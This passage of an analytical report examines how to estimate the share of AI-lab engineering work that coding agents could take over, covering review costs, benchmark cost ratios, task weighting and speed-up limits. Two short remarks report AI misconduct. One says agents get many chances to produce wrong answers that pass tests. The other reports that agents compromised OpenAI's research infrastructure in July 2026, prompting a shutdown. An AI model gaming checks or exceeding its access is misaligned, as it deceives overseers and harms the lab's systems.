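To estimate how much of its engineers' work an agent could take over, a lab should count the fix as two hours, however many chips were waiting, because that is the engineer time it would get back. The lab can report delay separately by measuring how much sooner the agent finishes. If the agent fixes the stalled run in half an hour, it takes over two hours of labour and, by finishing an hour and a half sooner, frees 15,000 chip-hours.

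## When is an agent cheaper than an engineer on the same item?

An agent can save money even if it fails more often than it succeeds, because a failed attempt may cost far less than an engineer's time. But somebody has to check each result, and that often costs more than running the agent.

### The break-even point

Suppose a team always tries the agent first. An engineer reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the item from scratch. With a for the cost of the agent's attempt, r for the review, h for the engineer doing the whole item and p for the agent's chance of success,

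expected cost = a + r + (1 − p) · h

The team pays for the attempt and the review every time, but pays h only when the agent fails. Trying the agent first is cheaper than h when

p > (a + r) / h

Take an item that would cost $500, or two hours of an engineer paid $250 an hour. The agent's attempt costs $40 and has a 46% chance of success, which is the unaided success rate that EconoTimes reports for OpenAI's agents in October on tasks of two to four hours. The result depends on the review:

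| | $100 review | $250 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt and review | $140 | $290 |
| Expected cost of redoing failures | $270 | $270 |
| Total | $410 | $560 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 28% | 58% |

The same agent saves $90 in the first case and loses $60 in the second. With a $250 review, the agent would lose money even if it cost nothing to run, because the total would still be $520.

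The formula may overstate the cost of using the agent. A failed attempt is sometimes a useful start, and if finishing it took 60% of the usual work, the total with a $250 review would fall to $452. An engineer's own work usually needs a review as well. If a colleague would spend the same $250 checking an engineer's fix, doing the item by hand costs $750 and trying the agent first costs $695, so the agent becomes cheaper. This assumes that both reviews take equally long, which understates the agent's cost if the reviewer can't ask it why it did something or can't trust the answer.

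The comparison also depends on whose time h measures. Three of the code issues that Kwa and colleagues timed took a maintainer about five minutes each, or $21 of work at $250 an hour. If the maintainer also needs five minutes to review an agent's fix, delegating the fix saves nothing, even before counting the cost of the agent. If the same fix would take a contractor more than an hour, it could easily be worth delegating.

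Items can also be too long to delegate. In the next table, the agent follows METR's success curve with a 50% time horizon of ten hours and the typical steepness. The agent costs $10 for each hour a person would need to do the item, and reviewing its work takes 15 minutes plus a fifth of the time a person would need. These costs are assumptions, and the savings are rounded to the nearest $10.

| Human time | Cost by hand | Break-even rate | Success rate | Expected saving |
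| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | $63 | 124% | 96% | −$20 |
| 2 hours | $500 | 37% | 80% | $220 |
| 10 hours | $2,500 | 27% | 50% | $590 |
| 40 hours | $10,000 | 25% | 23% | −$130 |

The agent is most reliable on the 15-minute items, but it loses money on them because an engineer takes longer to review the work than to do it. On the 40-hour items, the agent fails so often that the attempts and reviews cost more than the successes save. A lab that knows its own review times could work out the shortest and longest tickets on which the agent is cheaper.

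### Second attempts and missed mistakes

If the first attempt fails, the team can run the agent again. When attempts are independent, a second one is worth making under exactly the same condition as the first, since the team again pays a + r for a chance p of saving h. With up to n attempts before an engineer takes over,

expected cost = (a + r) · (1 − (1 − p)^n) / p + (1 − p)^n · h

As n grows, this approaches (a + r) / p. Repetition makes a good bet better and a bad one worse:

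| | One attempt | Two attempts | Until one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 review | $410 | $361 | $304 |
| $250 review | $560 | $592 | $630 |
| $100 review, but the same items always fail | $410 | $486 | No limit |

The last row matters because attempts usually aren't independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. A team that kept retrying those tasks would keep paying for reviews without getting a success. It makes sense to retry only when the first failure looks like bad luck, or when the engineer can tell the agent what went wrong.

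Automatic tests change the sums more than retries do. If a test suite could reject every failed attempt for almost nothing, an engineer would review only the successful one. With independent attempts, the $40 agent would then cost $87 on average to reach a success, plus $100 for one review, or $187 in all. This helps explain why coding is a comparatively good market for agents. (It also gives the agent many chances to find a wrong answer that passes the tests.)

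So far the review has caught every mistake. Let m be the share of bad results that get past the reviewer and L the damage each one does. Then

expected cost = a + r + (1 − p) · ((1 − m) · h + m · L)

Suppose 5% of bad results slip past the $100 review and each costs $10,000, perhaps by corrupting a week of experiments. The expected cost rises from $410 to $667, above the engineer's $500. The agent would break even if each missed error cost about $3,800 on average. Engineers make expensive mistakes too, so a full comparison would add their errors to the cost of doing the item by hand. Few labs are likely to know either error rate well, so it makes sense to start with items where mistakes are cheap to undo.

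### GDPval: 474 times cheaper, or 1.18 times

OpenAI applied essentially the same formula to GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of an expert doing one of the 220 public tasks at $361. They took review time from the software that graders used, which gave an average of 109 minutes, or $86. For p they used the rate at which graders preferred the model's work to the expert's. The table shows how many times cheaper the work becomes:

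| Model | Win rate | Ignoring review | One reviewed attempt | Repeated attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5's attempt cost about 76 cents. With a review and the expected cost of redoing failures, the total comes to about $307, a saving of 15%. The saving in time is smaller. On its own, GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert, but it was only 1.12 times faster after one reviewed attempt.

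GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model to run, but using it cost more than not using it. All four models need a success rate of about 24% to break even, because their running costs are tiny compared with the $86 review. GPT-4o succeeded only 12.5% of the time, and retrying it until it succeeded would nearly double the cost of the work.

The cost of review also limits how much any model could save. Even a free model that always succeeded would make these tasks only 4.2 times cheaper, because checking each one would still cost $86. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons in April 2026. If each of its attempts costs $10 (a guess) and a tie counts as a success, the expected cost is about $151 per task, or 2.4 times cheaper than the expert.

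These ratios probably overstate the saving in one respect. They match what the formula gives when it multiplies the average win rate by the average human cost, but the models won less often on longer tasks. If a model succeeds on a $100 task and fails on a $900 task, using the averages gives $250 of repair work per task (half of $500), while the real figure is $450.

Other choices make the models look worse than they were. An expert could sometimes use a file that lost the comparison instead of starting again. Graders also ranked two or more files, which probably takes longer than checking one, although seeing an expert's version alongside makes mistakes easier to spot. Patwardhan and colleagues add that in real use, people would improve their prompts between attempts and get quicker at reviewing.

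GDPval's analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Graders put about 3% of GPT-5's losing files in that category, or a little under 2% of all tasks. If reviewers missed one in ten of these mistakes, an average loss of about $30,000 each would cancel the saving from a single attempt.

OfficeVal's costs are easy to misread in the same way, because the model figures are for an attempt, while the human figure is for a job that a client would expect to be able to use. A model's attempt cost between $0.22 and $1.76 per item, against an average human price of $6.86, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that all the models are substantially cheaper than people. However, the best model scored 17.9 out of 100, and the human workers scored 27.8. If checking each attempt takes about 20 minutes and adds $1 at the same pay, the cheapest model would need to produce a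 usable file 18% of the time to break even, and the most expensive 40%.

Pay in OfficeVal works out to about $3 an hour, so even a small agent bill matters. An agent's price is much the same everywhere, but h varies with local wages, so an agent that loses money in one country could save a lot in another.

### Do longer items cost more per hour?

The calculation with METR's curve assumed that an agent's cost rises in proportion to the length of the item. People's pay roughly does, since an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. An agent's cost may rise faster than that, because a longer run can involve more retries and dead ends.

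*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) compares the hourly costs of AI agents and human engineers using a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. The chart shows how long a task each model could complete with a 50% success rate at different levels of spending. Ord divided the spending by the task length, measured in the hours a person would need, to get an hourly cost. Human engineers came out at about $120 an hour. At their cheapest points, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3.

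Near the limit of what a model could do, the cost rose steeply. The break-even rates below leave out review, so the true ones would be higher:

| | Agent's hourly cost | Agent's cost for the item | Human cost | Break-even rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, 45-minute item | $13 | $10 | $90 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 2-hour item | $120 | $240 | $240 | 100% |
| o3, 90-minute item | $350 | $525 | $180 | 292% |

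On these figures, GPT-5 costs about 25 times as much to run on an item that is less than three times as long, and o3 would not be cheaper than an engineer on the longest items it can handle, even if it never failed. Ord concludes that there is moderate evidence that agents' hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that their practical use will therefore fall further behind METR's time horizons.

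The method probably makes agents look much too expensive, though the worry behind it is reasonable. The spending on METR's chart is a per-task limit, and most tasks finish well below it. Suppose an agent solves most two-hour tasks for $5 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $80 each. The eight-hour successes help raise its 50% horizon to two hours, but they count only if the limit is at least $80. Dividing $80 by two hours gives $40 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost $2.50 an hour.

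In METR's data, a successful run near a model's horizon typically costs a few per cent of what a person would cost, and that share hasn't clearly risen as horizons have grown. The team also pays for failed runs, and agents may succeed mostly on the items that happen to be cheap. Even so, a few per cent leaves room for many failed attempts. Ord also notes that METR seems to have used the older o1's prices to estimate those of the OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-5, which look the most expensive.

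The cost of completing an item also falls quickly after a model first manages it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of benchmark performance has dropped by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, even though much of the frontier progress has come from more expensive models. If that rate held for long agent runs, an item that cost $1,000 to solve this year would cost $100 to $200 next year. Most benchmark questions are much shorter than a research ticket, so the rate for tickets could be quite different.

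### OpenAI's agent bill

Inside OpenAI, agents have become expensive enough to compare with salaries. OpenAI values its researchers' use at API prices, which are what outside developers pay to run its models. The October figures come from EconoTimes, and the last column divides them by $2,000, the cost of an eight-hour day at the $250 an hour assumed above:

| Agent use per researcher per day | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 | October use relative to pay |
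| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | over $600 | $2,400 | 1.2 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 | 11.5 |

The median OpenAI researcher's coding-agent use was 62% higher in October than in September, and the 90th percentile more than doubled. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson finds that this pace is recent. It can't last long, because twelve more doublings would take the median researcher's use to nearly $10 million a day.

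A bill of $2,400 doesn't mean that agents did $2,400 worth of a researcher's work. OpenAI says the increase could have several causes, including more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and the software around them behave. If an agent wrote twice as much before reaching the same answer, its bill would double without it replacing any more labour.

Running time doesn't measure how much engineer time an agent saves, either. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour, but an agent that spends eight hours on a bug an engineer could fix in two counts as a full day. Researchers also use agents for work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

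The list price isn't OpenAI's own cost either. An outside customer's payment has to cover more than the chips and electricity behind an answer, since it also helps pay for developing the model, selling it and, if all goes well, a profit. If running the agents costs OpenAI 40% of the list price, the median researcher's daily $2,400 is really $960. (The 40% is only an illustration.)

The right cost figure for a lab is what it gives up by running the agent. When some of its chips would otherwise be idle, the cost is little more than the electricity. When customers are waiting for capacity, every hour of internal use displaces a sale, and the cost could be close to the list price. It could be higher if the chips would have run a valuable experiment. The lab's cost changes from week to week. The list price is better for comparing agents in a published test because it is public and the same for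 every evaluator.

The choice may hardly matter for a typical work item. Cutting the cost of an attempt from $40 to $16 lowers the break-even success rate from 28% to 23% if review costs $100, and from 58% to 53% if review costs $250. But the choice matters a great deal for a researcher who uses $23,000 of agent time a day.

### Should an expensive success count?

An agent that solves a $500 item for $800 has shown it can do the work, though few managers would choose to use it. The item should still count toward an estimate of how many human hours agents could take over, as long as the agent frees the engineer's time.

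Suppose one agent costs $800 for the two-hour item, and an engineer can check its result in 12 minutes. It saves 1.8 hours of the engineer's time at a high price. Another agent costs $1, but its work takes the engineer two hours to check, so it saves no time and should not be credited with two hours despite its low price. In the earlier example with the $250 review, the engineer spends an hour checking and an average of 1.08 hours redoing failures, which is slightly longer than doing every item by hand.

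There are practical reasons to count expensive successes too. The agent's price may fall below the engineer's within a year, and a lab that can't hire enough engineers might pay $800 to free 1.8 hours of an engineer's time. A score that left these items out would rise whenever a company cut its prices, even though the agent's abilities hadn't changed.

A large enough budget can make almost any agent look capable. If an evaluator runs an agent 1,000 times and keeps the one attempt that passes, that success is little evidence that a team could afford to use the agent. The evaluator should therefore report two scores weighted by engineer hours, one counting every success and one counting only the successes that cost less than an engineer would. With both scores, the evaluator should state the spending limit, the prices used and the date of those prices.

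The second score has to be calculated for kinds of items, not single successes. Suppose an agent attempts ten items that would each take $500 of engineering, at $100 per attempt and $100 per review, and solves three. Counted alone, each success costs $200 and saves $300. But nobody knew beforehand which three the agent would solve, so all ten attempts and reviews have to be counted, and they cost $2,000 to replace $1,500 of engineering. The three solved items therefore count toward the first score but not the second.

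## What happens to the weights when cheap agents change which work gets done?

If trying an agent costs $140 including the review, and an engineer costs $500, a team has a reason to take on new work as well as hand over its existing work. It can run experiments that weren't worth paying an engineer to run and build tools that nobody had time for. Its engineers can then spend more of their hours on work the agent can't do.

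Weights from past tickets miss these changes because they describe the work people chose when every hour was a human hour.

### The same agent at 72% and 32%

Suppose a research team used to work 100 hours a week: 60 on coding, 30 on monitoring training runs and 10 on deciding what to try next. (The first two are what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* classes as engineering, as opposed to research.) An agent can do 80% of the coding, 80% of the monitoring and none of the deciding, so it covers

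0.6 × 80% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 0% = 72%

A year later the team still works 100 hours, but now spends 20 on coding, 20 on monitoring and 60 on deciding. The same agent covers

0.2 × 80% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.6 × 0% = 32%

The score has more than halved, although the agent is no worse. The agent's success may even have caused the drop, if people spent more time deciding because they had less coding to do.

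Even 32% may be too high, because it assumes that the coding people still do is like the coding they used to do. If the agent took over 80% of the old coding, people still do the 12 hours it couldn't, and they might spend the other eight reviewing its work. The 20 hours of monitoring could be six hours of work the agent couldn't do and 14 of checking its alerts. In that case the agent can't take over any of the team's present hours, because it already does all the work it can. A score based on present human hours falls towards zero as a team makes full use of its agent, and rises again only when the team gets a better one.

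Counting everything the agent does has the opposite problem. Suppose it also runs extra experiments and builds extra tools that would have taken a person 200 hours. If we weight both the old and new work by the hours a person would need, the agent covers (72 + 200)/(100 + 200), or 91%. But the agent didn't free those extra 200 hours, because nobody ever worked them.

### Old baskets and current baskets

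Price statisticians have a similar problem when shoppers change what they buy. Suppose a household buys ten coffees and ten teas a week at $1 each. Coffee goes up to $2, and the household switches to four coffees and 16 teas. The rise in prices depends on which basket of goods the statistician uses:

| | Cost at old prices | Cost at new prices | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old basket: 10 coffees, 10 teas | $20 | $30 | 50% |
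| Current basket: 4 coffees, 16 teas | $20 | $24 | 20% |

A Laspeyres index uses the old basket, and a Paasche index uses the current one. The Laspeyres index overstates the rise in the household's cost of living, because the household avoided some of the increase by switching to tea. The Paasche index understates it, because the household would rather have kept its coffee. The true rise usually lies between the two, so statisticians sometimes take their geometric mean, which is 34% here.

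For work items, hours take the place of the quantities bought and success rates take the place of prices. With H₀ for the past hours in each kind of work, H₁ for the present hours and s for the agent's success rate,

old-basket score = sum(H₀·s) / sum(H₀)

current-basket score = sum(H₁·s) / sum(H₁)

In the example, the old-basket score of 72% is the share of last year's work that the agent could do. It is useful for estimating how much of AI development has become automatable since a given date. The current-basket score of 32% is the share of today's human hours that the agent could free, provided those hours aren't mostly leftovers and reviews. It is more useful to a manager planning next year's hiring. The geometric mean of the two, 48%, measures neither share. Averaging two price indexes makes sense because both approximate the cost of living, but these two scores measure different things.

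Comparing agents over time is risky if the weights change as well. Suppose last year's agent could do only 40% of the coding, 40% of the monitoring and none of the deciding:

| | Past hours | Present hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last year's agent | 36% | 16% |
| This year's agent | 72% | 32% |

The score doubles if either set of hours is used for both years. But a lab that updated its weights every year and published only the latest score would have reported 36% last year and 32% this year. Readers would conclude that agents had become slightly worse at AI development, even though they had become twice as good at most of it.

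The lab can prevent this by scoring both agents on the same weights whenever it updates the weights. Statisticians do much the same when they link an old price basket to a new one. If the lab kept the old agent's success rate for each kind of work, it doesn't need to run that agent again unless the new weights include work the agent never attempted.

### Work that nobody would have done

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much new work agents create. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. The staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand.

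On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 16% of all their work was new, assuming the share of new work was unrelated to how much people used Claude.

The 27% is less precise than it looks. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people what share of their work with Claude would have gone undone without it, and offered five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, anyone whose true answer was zero counted as 10%, and the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%. The question also doesn't specify whether "work" means hours, tasks or output. If people counted tasks, and the tasks that would have gone undone were mostly small, the share of hours would be lower.

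Anthropic adds that the answers weren't anonymous and that people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to reply. The question is also hard to answer accurately, because an engineer who builds a dashboard with Claude in an hour may not know whether a colleague would have built it by hand six months later.

Even the low end of the range affects an estimate of how much labour agents replace. Suppose a lab's agents did work that would have taken people 1,000 hours. If 27% of that work was new, the agents replaced at most 730 hours of human work. That maximum would be 830 hours if 17% was new and 630 hours if 37% was.

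The transcripts also show agents doing extra work. Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for "papercuts", small annoyances that people would normally put off. Some of those fixes would have happened eventually, so they shouldn't all count as new work. The team that handles Claude's initial training used Claude Code mostly to build new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments.

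One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. Five approaches at ten hours each would take a person 50 hours, but a person working alone might have tried only the two most promising. In that case, the agents replaced 20 hours of work, not 50.

The study provides less evidence that people shifted their own hours toward tasks that Claude couldn't do. In almost every kind of work, staff reported spending somewhat less time and producing a lot more. Anthropic couldn't tell whether they used the saved time for more engineering, for checking Claude's output or for something outside work. Some people spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code.

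The staff said they kept high-level thinking and design for themselves, but many said the boundary kept shifting. Code design and planning rose from 1.0% of Claude Code use in February 2025 to 9.9% in August. These are shares of transcripts, so they don't show how much planning Claude did in total or how well it did it. Still, the increase is a reason not to assume that an agent's success rate on deciding will stay at zero.

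Improvement at deciding would barely affect a score that uses the old weights. If the agent in the example learned to do 20% of the deciding, its score would rise from 72% to 74% with the old weights and from 32% to 44% with the current ones. A lab that used only the old weights could miss progress on the work that now takes up most of its people's time.

Anthropic collected these data when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were its best models, so the 27% is a poor guide to the share of new work today. Agents can now do much larger jobs, which probably means more new work, but they can also do more of the work that people would have done anyway.

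### Sorting agents' work by type

To track changes in the work mix, a lab needs categories narrow enough to show them. The US government's O\*NET database is too broad for this. One of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI built its taxonomy of AI research work to provide more detail. It has six main categories:

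| Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside research |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

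Each category is divided into subcategories and then into tasks. "Run", for example, separates monitoring runs from keeping hardware clusters healthy and keeping the service for users reliable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI could plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This rule also works well for weights, because if a category combines work that agents do well with work they do badly, its success rate can change just because the mix of work changes.

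OpenAI used the taxonomy to classify the tokens, or small chunks of text, that its researchers' coding agents produced between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category grew over the period, notably technical help and monitoring runs.

Token counts, bills and running times for agents are all poor guides to the human hours replaced. An agent that checks a training run every minute overnight could produce thousands of words, while a person might have looked at the run three times before going to bed.

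OpenAI's evidence on technical help is more useful because it shows a change in what people did. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to work on improving its systems instead. Posts also declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Updating weights from 2025 would remove the cancelled office hours and add the system improvements that replaced them.

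The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI found that the rise coincided with greater use of its agents, but its computing power also grew a lot, so the rise can't be attributed to agents alone.

A change in which tasks people delegate can distort success rates as well as weights, and it may be one reason OpenAI's success rates rose. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of monitoring tasks and 20% of difficult coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the delegated tasks to half, the agent's overall success rate rises from 25% to 45% without any improvement in the model. Multiplying the new rate by the old hours would credit the agent with coding work it still can't do.

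### Keeping the weights up to date

The simplest response is to publish both scores, such as "72% of 2025 hours and 32% of 2026 hours", along with the hours and success rate for each kind of work, so readers can see how much the result depends on the work mix.

Every set of weights should have a date. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic built this index from about 15,000 tasks sampled from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped the tasks into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level.

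The Rundown AI reports that the index weights tasks by human working time, which could mean the time people spend on a task now or the time it would take them without AI. Using current time gives too little weight to tasks that Claude has taken over, as does any log of supervised work. If the index uses time without AI, new work that only Claude would do can inflate it. Any lab publishing a score like this should state which measure it used.

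A single month can also be unusual. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Over the next two and a half weeks, most of the computing for reinforcement-learning experiments on its Astra-class models went to runs testing safety and security improvements. Weights from those weeks would have misrepresented the lab's normal work. A full quarter of data would be safer and still recent enough to catch changes like those OpenAI saw between January and August.

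Old weights eventually have to be replaced because they give zero weight to work that didn't exist when the lab collected them. One engineer in Anthropic's study estimated that their job had shifted by at least 70% towards reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. Reviewing agents' code could be most of such an engineer's job today but almost absent from a 2023 task list. Tasks can also disappear. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they have other ways to communicate. It warns that if AI systems do research very differently from humans, a task list based on human workflows could entirely miss the important work.

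The lab should count new work separately and leave it out of both sums in the weighted score. When someone opens a ticket, the lab could ask whether the team would do the work by hand within three months if it had no agent. Asking beforehand is better than asking people to remember later, and the answer can't depend on whether the agent succeeded. For older work, the lab can check the backlog. If a low-priority ticket sat untouched for two years until an agent closed it in an afternoon, it was probably new work.

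The lab could then report that the agent covers 72% of the old work and also completed new work that would have taken a person about 200 hours. The lab shouldn't convert those hours into dollars, because they measure the size of the new work, not its value. If a team never built a dashboard that would have taken an engineer 20 hours at $250 an hour, it presumably thought the dashboard was worth less than $5,000. If it later paid $400, including review, for an agent to build it, it presumably thought the dashboard was worth at least $400. The dashboard's value to the team is then presumably between $400 and $5,000, and multiplying hours by wages always gives the top of that range.

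## When does a weighted score equal the share of work an agent could take over?

Suppose a lab has up-to-date weights, counts new work separately, and finds that its agent scores 37% by hours. The agent could take over 37% of the engineers' hours only if:

- the test items represent all the work the engineers do
- the weights match the hours people would need
- solved items take up no human time
- success on one item doesn't depend on how another turned out.

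Few labs will meet all four conditions, but a lab can often work out which way its score errs.

### Work that never becomes a ticket

Engineers do a lot of work without filing a ticket for it, such as answering colleagues' questions, sitting in meetings and deciding that an experiment isn't worth running. In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. By that estimate, an agent that solved every item in a benchmark of those two activities would score 100% but cover only 38% of a programmer's hours.

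The score can also be too low. OpenAI's agents seem to have taken over much of the troubleshooting that researchers used to bring to office hours, and many of those questions probably never had a ticket. But the score is more likely to be too high, because evaluators can only test work they can write down and check.

Anthropic has tried a measure for whole occupations that comes closer to the ideal. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) describes "effective AI coverage" as the share of a worker's duties, weighted by time, that Claude could perform successfully. Compared with the unweighted share of tasks for which people use Claude, effective coverage is lower for software developers and higher for data entry keyers, probably because entering data fills most of a keyer's day.

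### Human time, wrong weights and knock-on failures

People often help with the items an agent solves. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 1,819 academic scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise.

This help can raise success rates a lot. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that when businesses sent Claude requests through their own software, its success rate fell to 50% at tasks of about 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimates that in ordinary chats the rate falls to 50% at around 19 hours, and it attributes the difference to users correcting Claude as they go. A score based on the chats would be higher, but each success would free less time.

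Wrong weights make the score too high if a lab underestimates the items its agent fails.

Dependence between items matters because tests usually give the agent a clean start each time. Suppose a project has five ten-hour steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. Tested separately, the steps give a score of 80%. If the agent does them in a row and one uncaught mistake ruins everything after it, the expected share of good work is 54%, the average of 0.8, 0.8² and so on up to 0.8⁵. An engineer who takes over at the fifth step also has to read what the agent did in the first four. (Dependence can help too, since what the agent learns about the code in one step may make the next easier.)

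These errors add up quickly. Suppose only 60 of a team's 100 hours go into tickets, and the agent can do none of the rest. With a score of 37%, it solves tickets worth 22.2 hours. If people spend a quarter of those hours steering and checking, and also lose a tenth of the hours on the failed tickets to useless attempts, then

hours freed = 22.2 − 5.55 − 3.78 ≈ 12.9

The agent takes over about 13% of the team's work, roughly a third of what the score suggests.

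### From share to speed

Even a correct share of hours is not a speed-up. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If an agent makes a share f of the time k times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If the agent's part takes no time at all, the speed-up reaches its limit of 1/(1 − f):

| Share of the time | Agent ten times as fast | Agent's part takes no time |
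| --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 37% | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| 72% | 2.84 | 3.57 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.90 | 20 |

Raising the share of work an agent can take over from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum overall speed-up, while raising it from 10% to 15% increases the maximum by only 6%. When the share is small, even a very large speed-up of that part saves little time overall. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a research project in which literature review and hypothesis generation take 5% of the time. Making both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

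The share f has to be a share of elapsed time, not of labour hours, because waiting for training runs counts too.

Amdahl's formula also assumes that the parts of the job are done one after another. Suppose one engineer cleans data for six days while another writes model code for four, and one of them then spends two days putting the results together. The project takes eight days and uses 12 days of labour. If an agent writes the code instantly, the project still takes eight days, because the last step has to wait for the data. The formula would give a speed-up of 1.5, because the agent saves a third of the labour. If the second engineer instead helps clean the data and cuts that work from six days to three, the project takes five days, a speed-up of 1.6.

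Adding people doesn't usually cut the time in proportion. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, which holds that the communication burden grows with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 20 people form 190. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) expects similar limits for automated researchers, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and many researchers working at once can duplicate one another's work. Trammell points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

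A team can also use the time it saves to do more work, as Gustafson's law assumes. If coding takes 37 of 100 hours and an agent does it ten times as fast, the same 37 hours produce 370 hours' worth of code. The week's total output rises from 100 hours' worth to 433, or 4.3 times as much, compared with 1.5 times under Amdahl's law. The larger figure is right only if the extra code is as valuable as the original code.

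### Why economists weight by cost

Economists usually ask how much more an organisation could produce with the same resources. For small improvements, the answer depends on how much it spends on each activity. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, applies this to a whole economy. In the form given by *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018), it is

productivity growth = sum(spending share × productivity gain)

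with the sum running over all industries. An industry's share is its sales divided by the economy's total output. (The shares can add up to more than 100%, because steel counts once when a carmaker buys it and again in the price of the car.)

Suppose a lab spends $5 million of its $100 million budget on preparing data, and an agent makes that work 10% more productive. The lab saves about $0.5 million and can produce roughly 0.5% more. If staff cost $25 million in total, data preparation might take a fifth of their hours, so weighting by hours would put the gain at 2%. That is a reasonable estimate of the labour saved, but it is four times the gain in output because most of the budget goes on other things, such as chips.

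The theorem works because a well-run lab has already divided its budget so that the last dollar adds the same amount everywhere. A small saving is then worth its dollar value wherever it occurs, and rearranging the budget afterwards adds almost nothing. This requires prices to reflect what things are worth, as they do in the competitive equilibrium assumed by the proof in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025). Ordinary frictions can break the result. In the model of *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), the theorem is guaranteed to hold only if borrowing is free for every industry. A shortage of chips could similarly break it for a lab.

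Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a similar rule for research, in which a small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of spending. If that share is a third, making the machines 10% better speeds up research by about 3%. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies track the capital share of their research spending, which would provide this weight. However, Jones warns that non-labour spending also includes buildings and materials that AI can't replace.

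### Large gains change the weights

Hulten's theorem can mislead when the change is large. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a version of it to estimate how much AI will raise US productivity over ten years. The paper multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by the productivity boost on those tasks (175.1%) and labour's share of costs (57%), which gives about 20%. But a 175% boost is large. If the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, making the tasks behind 11% of its costs (19.9% of 57%) 2.75 times as productive raises output by only about 8%.

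Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend the theorem to large changes, which can alter the spending shares. Their best-known example is oil, whose share rose from about 2% in 1970 to about 7.5% around 1980, according to a chart in NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*. A 10% cut in oil supply would reduce output by 0.2% at the 1970 share and by 0.75% at the 1980 share. Baqaee and Farhi find that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks.

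By contrast, each further improvement to an activity adds less, because the activity's share of spending usually falls as it gets cheaper, and slow-improving activities take up more of the budget. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that this effect reduced total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

### Two activities that both have to be done

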